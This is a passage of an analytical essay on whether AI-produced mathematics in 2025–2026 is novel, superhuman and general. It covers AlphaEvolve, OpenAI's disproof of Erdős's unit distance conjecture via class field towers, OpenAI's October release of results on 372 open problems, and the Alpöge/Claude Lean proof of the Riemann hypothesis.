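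The novelty of AlphaEvolve's results seems to come from the whole loop, since neither the language model's suggestions nor the scorer would have produced them alone. Its generality comes partly from the method, which Google also used to schedule jobs in its data centres and speed up Gemini's training, and partly from the language model, which can write sensible code for all these tasks without retraining. AlphaEvolve is therefore more general than AlphaZero, which needs a new network for every game. It also differs from Castle, the imaginary product that joins a chess engine to a chatbot, because the model's broad knowledge does help produce the new results.

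The evidence for generality is weaker on the same-performance reading. The 48-multiplication scheme is the best candidate, because the model applied techniques from training neural networks to a problem in algebra. But the researchers had already made that connection when they supplied the starting program, and the model added refinements that many machine-learning engineers would know. The scheme is novel, and superhuman in the sense that people had looked for one without success, but it does not show much understanding that applies across domains.

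### Whether search counts as insight

A commenter on Demski's post calls FunSearch "a very non-central example" of a language model proving something. The commenter says DeepMind specially trained the model and used it as one part of a larger system, which nobody could simply keep running to get more theorems.

The objection is partly right about FunSearch. The commenter thought its models had trained specifically on mathematics, but Novikov and colleagues say they had trained only on code. The rest of the objection is weaker now that AlphaEvolve has produced new results on many problems using general-purpose models without special training. Somebody still has to write a scorer for each problem, though, and most of the results are better constructions, not theorems.

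The commenter who compared mathematical insight to a search would credit an insight jointly to the language model that proposes ideas and the person who selects and develops them. On this view, people who credit only the human until a model can do the whole job will see a sudden jump in ability, even though the model has been taking over the work gradually.

A result should not be dismissed merely because a search produced it. Search is part of how AlphaZero plays chess, and discarded drafts are part of how a mathematician reaches a proof. But the comparison with mathematicians is less convincing for generality. A mathematician usually has to judge which half-finished ideas are promising, often by drawing on other subjects, whereas AlphaEvolve leaves most of that judgement to a scorer that somebody wrote for the problem. A model that found a proof without such a scorer would have to do much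 more of the judging itself. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) recounts that by 2026 general-purpose models were also resolving open problems, in some cases without a search program.

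## The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry, without a scorer like AlphaEvolve's to guide it. Its proof is the first strong candidate for a single performance that is novel, superhuman and general.

### Counting unit distances

The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row can have eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid has 12. A large square grid has about 2*n* pairs.

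Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, saw that a finer grid produces more unit distances because diagonals can also have length 1. If adjacent points are 1/5 apart, each point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column. Since 3² + 4² = 5², it is also one unit from the points three steps one way and four the other. That makes 12 points at distance 1 instead of four. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

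A finer spacing puts more of these neighbours outside the grid, which can reduce the total. In a 16 by 16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 unit distances and 1/√65 gives only 912, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. By choosing the spacing well, Erdős obtained at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* slowly tends to infinity, so the exponent falls towards 1.

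Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The best known upper limit is much higher. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3). Nobody has improved that exponent since, according to the reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent*.

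OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, and for infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements of *n* points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart. This refutes the conjecture however small δ is. The model did not calculate δ, but human mathematicians simplified its proof, and their version gives a δ of about 6 × 10^-38. Sawin (2026) raised this to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. The upper limit allows a δ of up to 1/3.

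Even the improved arrangement beats Erdős's grid only for enormous numbers of points. If *c* is the natural logarithm of 2, as a standard calculation for the grid suggests, n^0.014 exceeds n^(c/log log n) only when *n* has roughly 10^21 digits or more.

### From the grid to number fields

The new construction starts from another way of describing Erdős's grid. Let the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of -1, stand for the point *a* steps across and *b* steps up. These numbers are the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes have factors among them, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 - *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 - 2*i*). Taking one factor from each pair gives

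(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 - 2*i*) = 8 - *i*,

which are two of the steps of length √65. Each further prime offers another choice between two factors and so doubles the number of directions. But it also makes the steps longer, so the grid has to grow. Erdős needed ever larger primes, which is why his gain fades.

A number field extends the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations, such as √2 or *i*. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify a member. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2, and the obvious way to generalise is to choose another field and again let the primes grow. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, explains in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that this only gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses. Someone who tried it would have no reason to think that changing the field helps.

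The model instead kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow. In a field of degree *f* where each of *t* primes splits into *f* factors, adding *i* splits every factor into a mirror-image pair, like 2 + *i* and 2 - *i*. This gives *tf* pairs and 2^(*tf*) ways to choose one member from each. Dividing a number by its mirror image gives a number of absolute value 1, which is a step of length 1. For example, (2 + *i*)/(2 - *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5.

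In most number fields, some factors may exist only as ideals, which are sets of numbers that stand in for missing factors. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number. If there are *h* classes, some class contains at least 2^(*tf*)/*h* of the choices, and these yield that many different unit steps. The construction therefore needs fields in which *h* grows more slowly than 2^(*tf*). Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build suitable infinite sequences of fields, known as class field towers.

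The last part of the proof maps these numbers to the plane. With *i* added, each number in the field has *f* complex coordinates, so the numbers with a suitable fixed denominator form a regular grid in 2*f* dimensions. The model took the grid points in a bounded region and kept only their first coordinate. No two points map to the same place, and any two that differ by a unit step are exactly one unit apart.

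OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that the region has at most e^(*Bf*) points, with an average of at least e^(*γf*/2) neighbours each, where *B* and *γ* are positive constants. Both bounds are exponential in *f*, so if the region has *n* points, the average number of neighbours is at least *n*^(*γ*/(2*B*)). This is a fixed power of *n*, which Erdős's grid never achieves.

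Number theorists already had most of the parts of the proof. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout a tower. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about ideal classes for another purpose, and other researchers had used towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Codes and packings are naturally high-dimensional, whereas the unit distance problem is about the plane. Alon and colleagues say that the proof added two new things: it let the degree tend to infinity in this setting, and it used two lemmas to turn the resulting numbers into points in the plane.

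### How the model found the proof

OpenAI was testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. Another AI had written the prompt, which the OpenAI paper reproduces. The prompt called for either a proof or a disproof and stated that partial progress would not count. Including the option of a disproof may have helped, since most experts assumed the conjecture was true.

An automated grader rated the answer as likely correct before anyone at the company examined it. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney then checked the proof, and outside number theorists confirmed it. Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people later improved the presentation with help from OpenAI's Codex.

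OpenAI did not say how many problems were in the collection or how many of the model's other answers were wrong. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper that one success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. The result is therefore good evidence of what the model can do, but not of how reliably it can do it.

OpenAI published the model's final answer verbatim but released its reasoning only as a 125-page edited summary, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. The first few pages cover ideas that failed. One was to arrange the points like the corners of a many-dimensional cube, which gives only about *n* log *n* pairs at unit distance. Others used roots of unity, finite fields or the rigidity of frameworks.

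On the sixth page the model writes that the best arrangements might need number fields of enormous degree, and that this may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". It has an outline of the whole argument by about page 65. It then rechecks the details and replaces its bound on the number of ideal classes, which relied on an inequality it had not justified. Near the end it switches to a different kind of tower to avoid a technical difficulty.

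After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing power. Understanding AI reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the most computing power. At that rate, five independent runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success, so the discovery was not a fluke. It may still have required a lot of trial and error, because a single run can try and abandon many ideas. The article adds that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got OpenAI's already released GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint.

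### Original ideas or a short list of hints

The result is novel in the ordinary sense that nobody had disproved the conjecture before. Gowers would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". People disagree about how original the paper's ideas are.

The number theorist Arul Shankar writes in the companion paper that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He points to two changes from Erdős's method. The model fixed the primes and varied the field, which is familiar in some parts of number theory, and it used a tower of fields of growing degree, which is much less common. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more modest, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally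 new that nobody saw coming".

Gowers approaches the question through hint length, the number of bits of hints that experts would need to reconstruct a proof. In Alon and colleagues he suggests three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded in size.

The first hint carries more than one bit of information here, because experts expected a proof. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. The second is routine advice. The third came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but probably would not reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers's impression is that the total is "fairly short", since an expert could look up many of the remaining ideas.

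He contrasts this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled a related Erdős problem about how few different distances *n* points can determine. That proof brought several surprising ideas into geometry, and Gowers guesses that its hint sequence would be quite a bit longer. He calls this comparison wild speculation and says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the new proof in detail.

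A short sequence of hints can still be hard to find if the early ones bring no visible progress. Sawin's calculation shows that the natural generalisation gives only the old bound, so an expert would see no progress from the second hint alone and would have to find the second and third together.

Shankar and Gowers can therefore both be right. Experts lacked only a few ideas, but one of those ideas was unusual and hard to recognise as promising. In Boden's terms, the proof mainly combines known methods, but also reverses what stays fixed and what varies.

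Other mathematicians soon built on the disproof, which is evidence that its method is useful for more than one problem. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques against the sum-product conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Erdős's conjecture is, roughly, that a finite set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. Their paper, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), appeared within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applied number fields to another geometry problem and credited the decisive new idea to GPT-5.6 Pro. The method therefore meets much of the RAND commentary's standard for discovery, which is a new concept that people can understand and build on.

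Sawin describes serious obstacles to extending the method to the problem that Guth and Katz studied or to unit distances in three dimensions.

Wood also objects that the model's write-up did not properly credit closely related ideas in the literature. The verbatim answer calls its tower argument "standard" and names Golod and Shafarevich, but it does not mention Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna or Ellenberg and Venkatesh. This fault in the scholarship makes the proof look more original than it was, though the disproof is no less new.

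### Better than which mathematicians

Mathematicians had worked hard on this problem. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof. In April 2026 Bloom listed it among ten leading Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy questions that nobody had tried. The model solved it about a month later.

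However, mathematicians probably spent much of their effort trying to prove the conjecture. Bloom lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet to find the counterexample. A good mathematician had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, and believe that other number fields were worth exploring at length. They also had to know enough class field theory, the subject that provides the towers, to see that suitable fields exist. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

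Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto came close to finding a disproof. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields, but kept their degree bounded. Letting the degree increase had seemed possible but "very scary", because there were many ways to set up the construction and most such attempts fail. He suggests that AI may have an advantage in being able to explore such constructions for longer without becoming overwhelmed. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and wide technical knowledge.

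Wood proposes a stricter comparison. She believes that if the experts behind the companion paper had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's answer. This is plausible, given how close Tsimerman came and how quickly the group simplified the proof. Sawin noticed that one fixed prime was enough where the model had used many, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower.

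But Wood's imaginary team starts with Gowers's first hint, and whoever assembled it would have to know that a problem in plane geometry needed experts on class field towers. Wood herself says there was no particular reason to bring such a group together. Her comparison also cannot be tested now that mathematicians know the answer.

The performance was therefore superhuman compared with what mathematicians, including the best specialists in the field, had achieved in 80 years. It is uncertain whether it was superhuman compared with an ideal team that already knew where to look. Benson-Tilsen's own bar for "superhuman" is too low for him to insist on the second comparison.

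### What the import from number theory shows

The proof uses deep facts about number fields to answer a geometry question that a child can understand. It is stronger evidence of generality than AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme, for which the researchers supplied the link between subjects. OpenAI's prompt mentioned only points and distances, so the model had to find the connection to number fields and judge whether it was promising.

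The two subjects already had some connection, though, which the model extended a long way. Erdős's own grid depends on facts about primes, and Alon and colleagues say that the idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields was not altogether new.

The edited reasoning is also relevant to Benson-Tilsen's doubt that language models have a feel for mathematical objects and can sense which facts still hold after a change. When the model replaced its first kind of tower, it worked out which parts of the argument would still hold. According to OpenAI's summary, it also tested the construction against a theorem of Leopold Kronecker that seemed to rule out so many unit steps. The theorem applies to algebraic integers, the analogue of whole numbers in these fields, and the model recognised that it doesn't cover the construction's steps because they have denominators.

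A student who had only memorised the theorem could easily miss that distinction. The passages look like understanding, although a rewritten summary is weaker evidence than the original reasoning would be. The passages also concern closely related parts of mathematics, so they do not show that the model could use what it knows about number fields in chemistry or economics. Nor do they show that it learned the subject from as few examples as a person would need.

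### A counterexample instead of a proof

When Gowers first heard the news, he mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved the next day to learn that the model had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked, though he does not claim this happened.

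Bloom was also less impressed once he learned that the result was a counterexample rather than a proof. A proof would probably have introduced powerful geometric tools or revealed hidden structure in arrangements of points, whereas the counterexample tells geometers less about geometry. He gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it improved their understanding, because it shows that number theory matters more to such problems than they had suspected.

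The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Some counterexamples are single objects that a program can find by checking millions of candidates, but this one is an infinite family, and proving that it works took a long argument. The model therefore had to prove a theorem to refute the conjecture. The result doesn't show whether the model could have invented a new theory if the problem had required one.

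If "novel", "superhuman" and "general" have their ordinary meanings, the disproof has all three properties on the same-performance reading. It was new and useful, it succeeded where the best specialists had failed, and it connected distant parts of mathematics. It is therefore a counterexample to the two-of-three claim as applied to the AI of 2026. It is also a counterexample on the same-system reading, because a system that shows all three properties in one proof has shown each of them.

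The answer changes under stricter definitions. If "novel" requires a fundamentally new concept, the proof's novelty is debatable, because most of the mathematical tools it uses already existed. If "superhuman" means better than an assembled team that knows to look for a counterexample, Wood's judgement is evidence against calling the proof superhuman. If "general" requires understanding beyond mathematics, the proof cannot show whether the model qualifies, because that would require evidence of what the same model can do in other subjects.

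## Hundreds of open problems and the Riemann hypothesis

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture left two doubts. It was one success from an unknown number of attempts, and it was a counterexample, and Gowers found it easier to imagine a computer producing a counterexample than a deep proof. AI systems produced many more results between July and November 2026, which greatly reduce both doubts.

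### The Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes equations

In July, AI produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). Another polynomial map, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* - *x*²), undoes this one. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

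Over the complex numbers, a counterexample is a map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same point. Checking one is routine algebra. The result was famous, but it is weak evidence that AI can construct a long proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that a singularity can form. It consisted of a Lean proof and a manuscript in ordinary mathematical language, as the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede explain in *After Math* (2026).

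Credit was disputed from the start. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted closely related work with Levent Alpöge and an account of his dealings with OpenAI, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The pair had proved that singularities form in several fluid equations, including those for a frictionless fluid, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) wrote that their arguments contained significant AI input, that the pair had spent weeks reworking them, and that outside events had forced the two to publish far earlier than planned.

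They were extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. It repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each ripple exponentially until it dominates, and then the next ripple is added. So people had supplied a promising strategy before AI completed it. Two groups also published within hours of each other, which suggests that the problem was within reach of specialists with strong AI tools, though not necessarily of specialists without them.

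### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company credits the results to an "internal frontier model" and says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

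OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the results can, unusually, be expressed as a share of all the problems it was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results. The table treats the paper's percentages as shares of the 372 problems and compares each category with the 4,000. The categories overlap.

| Outcome | Number | Share of 372 | Share of 4,000 |
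|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Problem fully solved | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Counterexample | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |

Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples. The other 294 prove or disprove general statements, so the model could do more than find odd constructions.

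A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, though four days is a short time to find mistakes.

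Undiscovered errors would have to be very common to change the overall conclusion. About 216 of the results had no complete Lean proof. If one in five of those were wrong, 329 results would remain and the success rate would fall from 9.3% to 8.2%.

A Lean proof also solves the original problem only if the formal statement matches it. Leech and colleagues observed that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the Lean statements. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that in mid-November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that some of the recommended checks had still not been run on many of the October proofs.

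### What a success rate of 9% means

Nobody has tested mathematicians on the same 4,000 problems, with three hours for each problem. But specialists had left these problems open, and a specialist who spent one afternoon on each would rarely solve any. By that standard, solving 6% of them completely is far better than human performance.

The comparison is less lopsided if it includes failed attempts, which the three-hour average leaves out. If those also took three hours each, the model used 12,000 hours in all, or about 32 hours per result and 51 hours per full solution. ChatGPT Pro may also do much more reasoning in an hour than a person does. Still, 12,000 hours is only six working years, and hardly any mathematician solves 234 open problems in that time.

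Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a result cost between $100 and $1,000. They point out that this rules out swarms of 10,000 agents, which OpenAI had used before. The objection that machines win through quantity of effort is therefore weaker here than it was for AlphaEvolve.

The release also eases the worry, raised by Gemini's results on Erdős problems, that AI solves only obscure problems. In October, the solved problems included 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. The ranking is debatable because AI systems drew up the list, but Leech and colleagues also judge at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

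The success rate does not measure the model's reliability, because it doesn't distinguish problems on which the model produced no proof from problems on which it produced a false one. If the model also produced 500 wrong proofs and OpenAI discarded them, the success rate would still be 9.3%, but only 43% of the model's claimed proofs would have been right. The 372 results are also not independent. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release.

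### What the Riemann hypothesis states

The October result closest to the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to nearly all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann found that the places where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros are easy to find and are called trivial. All the others lie in a vertical strip where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann proposed that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is exactly 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

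Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions get narrower higher up. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

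The difference between 7/8 and 1/2 is large. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10^16. Ignoring smaller factors, a bound of 7/8 allows an error of up to 10^14 (100 trillion) in the standard estimate of that number, while a bound of 1/2 allows at most about 10^8 (100 million).

On 20 November Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how evenly the primes are spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

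### Adapting Stepanov's argument

The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. Mathematicians proved the corresponding hypothesis for that version in the 1940s.

Stepanov's argument limits the number of points of a certain kind by using a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 points. But a zero can count more than once, as in (*x* - 3)², which has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3. If the polynomial has a zero of multiplicity 20 at every point, the limit drops from 1,000 points to 50.

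The usual way to detect multiplicity is to differentiate the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the same sense. Alpöge describes using theta lifts instead in the letter that accompanied the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries, and each lift in a chain can stand in for one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of about √*X* lifts to study the primes up to *X*, which means about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

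Alpöge thinks this line alone would astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of similar moments. He says he had a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, one of them already new, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he has little mastery of automorphic forms on larger symmetry groups, which much of the later argument depends on.

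OpenAI's work also contributed. Alpöge's timeline starts with a determinant based on Stepanov's method in the release of 6 October and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November, 41 days later.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Torres reports that versions in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages. Checkers did not have to read the code or the pages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files the same day, as his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records.

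On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and that Alpöge's code compiled without errors. Two independent tools showed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

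These checks rule out the usual ways a computer proof can mislead, such as a developer changing a definition so that the famous theorem becomes trivial. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports that his own checks also found no errors and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too. Most of the 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary, and the length of the first version is a poor measure of how complicated the underlying ideas are.

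### Whether the models were general-purpose

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have built a system only for number theory. If they had, these proofs would resemble AlphaFold's predictions, which are novel and superhuman but not general. Claude is a family of general-purpose models that people use for tasks as different as programming and writing letters. OpenAI calls its system a frontier model, plans to release it to scientists, and has used it to get results in many branches of mathematics and computer science.

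Both cases are somewhat uncertain. Tao describes Alpöge's tool as "an internal AI model" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so it may differ from the public version of Claude. OpenAI said in May that the model behind the unit distance disproof had no special training for mathematics, but did not repeat this in its October announcement. Both companies may have trained their models heavily on mathematics with verifiable rewards. A model trained this way can still be general-purpose, but it would be less surprising if it were much better at proofs than at tasks that can't be checked automatically.

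### The human share

Alpöge chose the problem, supplied the key analogy and worked with Claude for months. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasted this expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. One can reasonably object that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together, so the proof does not show what Claude could do alone.

By Gowers's formula, a 20-bit hint from an expert cuts the number of possibilities to search by a factor of about a million. If Alpöge's simplified setting was such a hint, it may have been decisive even though it makes up a tiny part of the finished proof. Alpöge has also said he may have built some poor choices into the argument, so his guidance probably created some extra work as well as saving some.

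People divide the credit differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities call it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate him, while Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof". To test the two-of-three claim, we only need to ask whether Claude's own part was novel, superhuman and general, which doesn't require settling who deserves the prize. By Alpöge's account, the idea of chaining theta lifts grew out of their joint work, but Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Much of what followed was in a subject he had not mastered, so he could hardly have dictated it.

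His account is the main evidence for this, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But mathematicians rarely understate their part in solving the most famous problem in their field, and he could have advertised Claude without admitting that he doesn't fully understand his own proof.

The October release is better evidence of what a model can do alone. A person chose each problem, but for most of the results nobody suggested an approach or corrected the model along the way. The 7/8 theorem, the result closest to the Riemann hypothesis, is an exception. OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have needed more human help, more computing, or both.

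People were also still attempting proofs without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

### Proof without understanding

De Toffoli and Duede object that answering a mathematical problem is not enough to solve it. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible proof, which shows people why a statement is true and gives them ideas they can use elsewhere. Until recently the two nearly always came together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. On their view, AI will not really have solved the Navier–Stokes problem until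 people have an intelligible proof of the result.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so mathematicians valued the problem more for the methods they expected to develop while solving it than for its direct use. If AI solves it first, they may never develop those methods.

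A written proof that accompanies Lean code does not always help. Torres describes a paper by Alexander Bastounis and colleagues showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written one. Anyone who studies the written proof is therefore studying an argument that no computer has checked.

Alpöge and his collaborators announced three results on 20 November, and Tao ranks them by how well people have "digested" them. The first, on singularities in a frictionless fluid with no outside force, has a proof that people can read. The second extends this to the Navier–Stokes equations. Its paper is readable in principle and follows one of the routes that experts expected, but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean.

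People have begun to study the proofs. Working with three AI systems, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove. People have gone further with some of the October results. Thirteen days after OpenAI's release, Tao published a sketch of the proof that Siegel zeros, a troublesome kind of hypothetical zero, do not exist. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), he invited others to use AI to explore related arguments, with the aim of improving human understanding rather than replacing it.

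Constantin reports in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". That seems right about mathematics as a human activity, but the results could still be novel, superhuman and general.

### Not understood and not novel

A proof can be new even if nobody understands it. AlphaZero's best ideas were new, although grandmasters who studied them could not put them into words. Similarly, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the October papers contain "clever new ideas", and he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could use them to do all sorts of new things.

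Benson-Tilsen's definition also requires a novel output to be useful, and understanding matters more for this requirement. Some October results have little direct use. One speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, by lowering an exponent from 1 to a number so close to 1 that Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. But a theorem can be useful to mathematicians before they understand its proof. Many papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version. Those results no longer need the assumption, and mathematicians can rely on them as soon as they trust the Lean check.

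There is also evidence that people can build on AI's results quickly. Alpöge saw a use for the determinant in OpenAI's release and reached the Riemann hypothesis within six weeks. Tao may still be right to fear spoiled problems in some fields, but in this case an AI result led to a greater one. Alpöge had a powerful model's help, so this does not show that a mathematician working alone could have built on the release as fast.

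The lack of understanding does, for now, prevent a full assessment of how original the ideas are. The Riemann hypothesis was unproved before November, so the result is certainly novel. The proof may contain new concepts of the kind Boden would call transformational, or it may mostly connect existing theories with great skill. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the 7/8 theorem contains a new sieve (a method of counting what remains after one removes certain numbers) and that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. This sounds more like combination, although people had failed to find it.

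### A machine's style of proof

Another objection is that AI proves theorems in its own way, so its success in mathematics may not reflect the understanding a mathematician would need. The first version of the Riemann proof did not read like human work. Alpöge recalls with amusement that Claude's write-up started its first theorem by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2, which no number theorist would bother to write down.

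But a style of writing is weak evidence about the thinking behind it. Lean requires every step, however obvious, and a model that has learned to satisfy such a checker gains little from being brief. The shorter version proves the same theorem without most of that detail. The suggestion to use √*X* theta lifts is also short and surprising, and an expert could recognise its importance before checking whether it worked.

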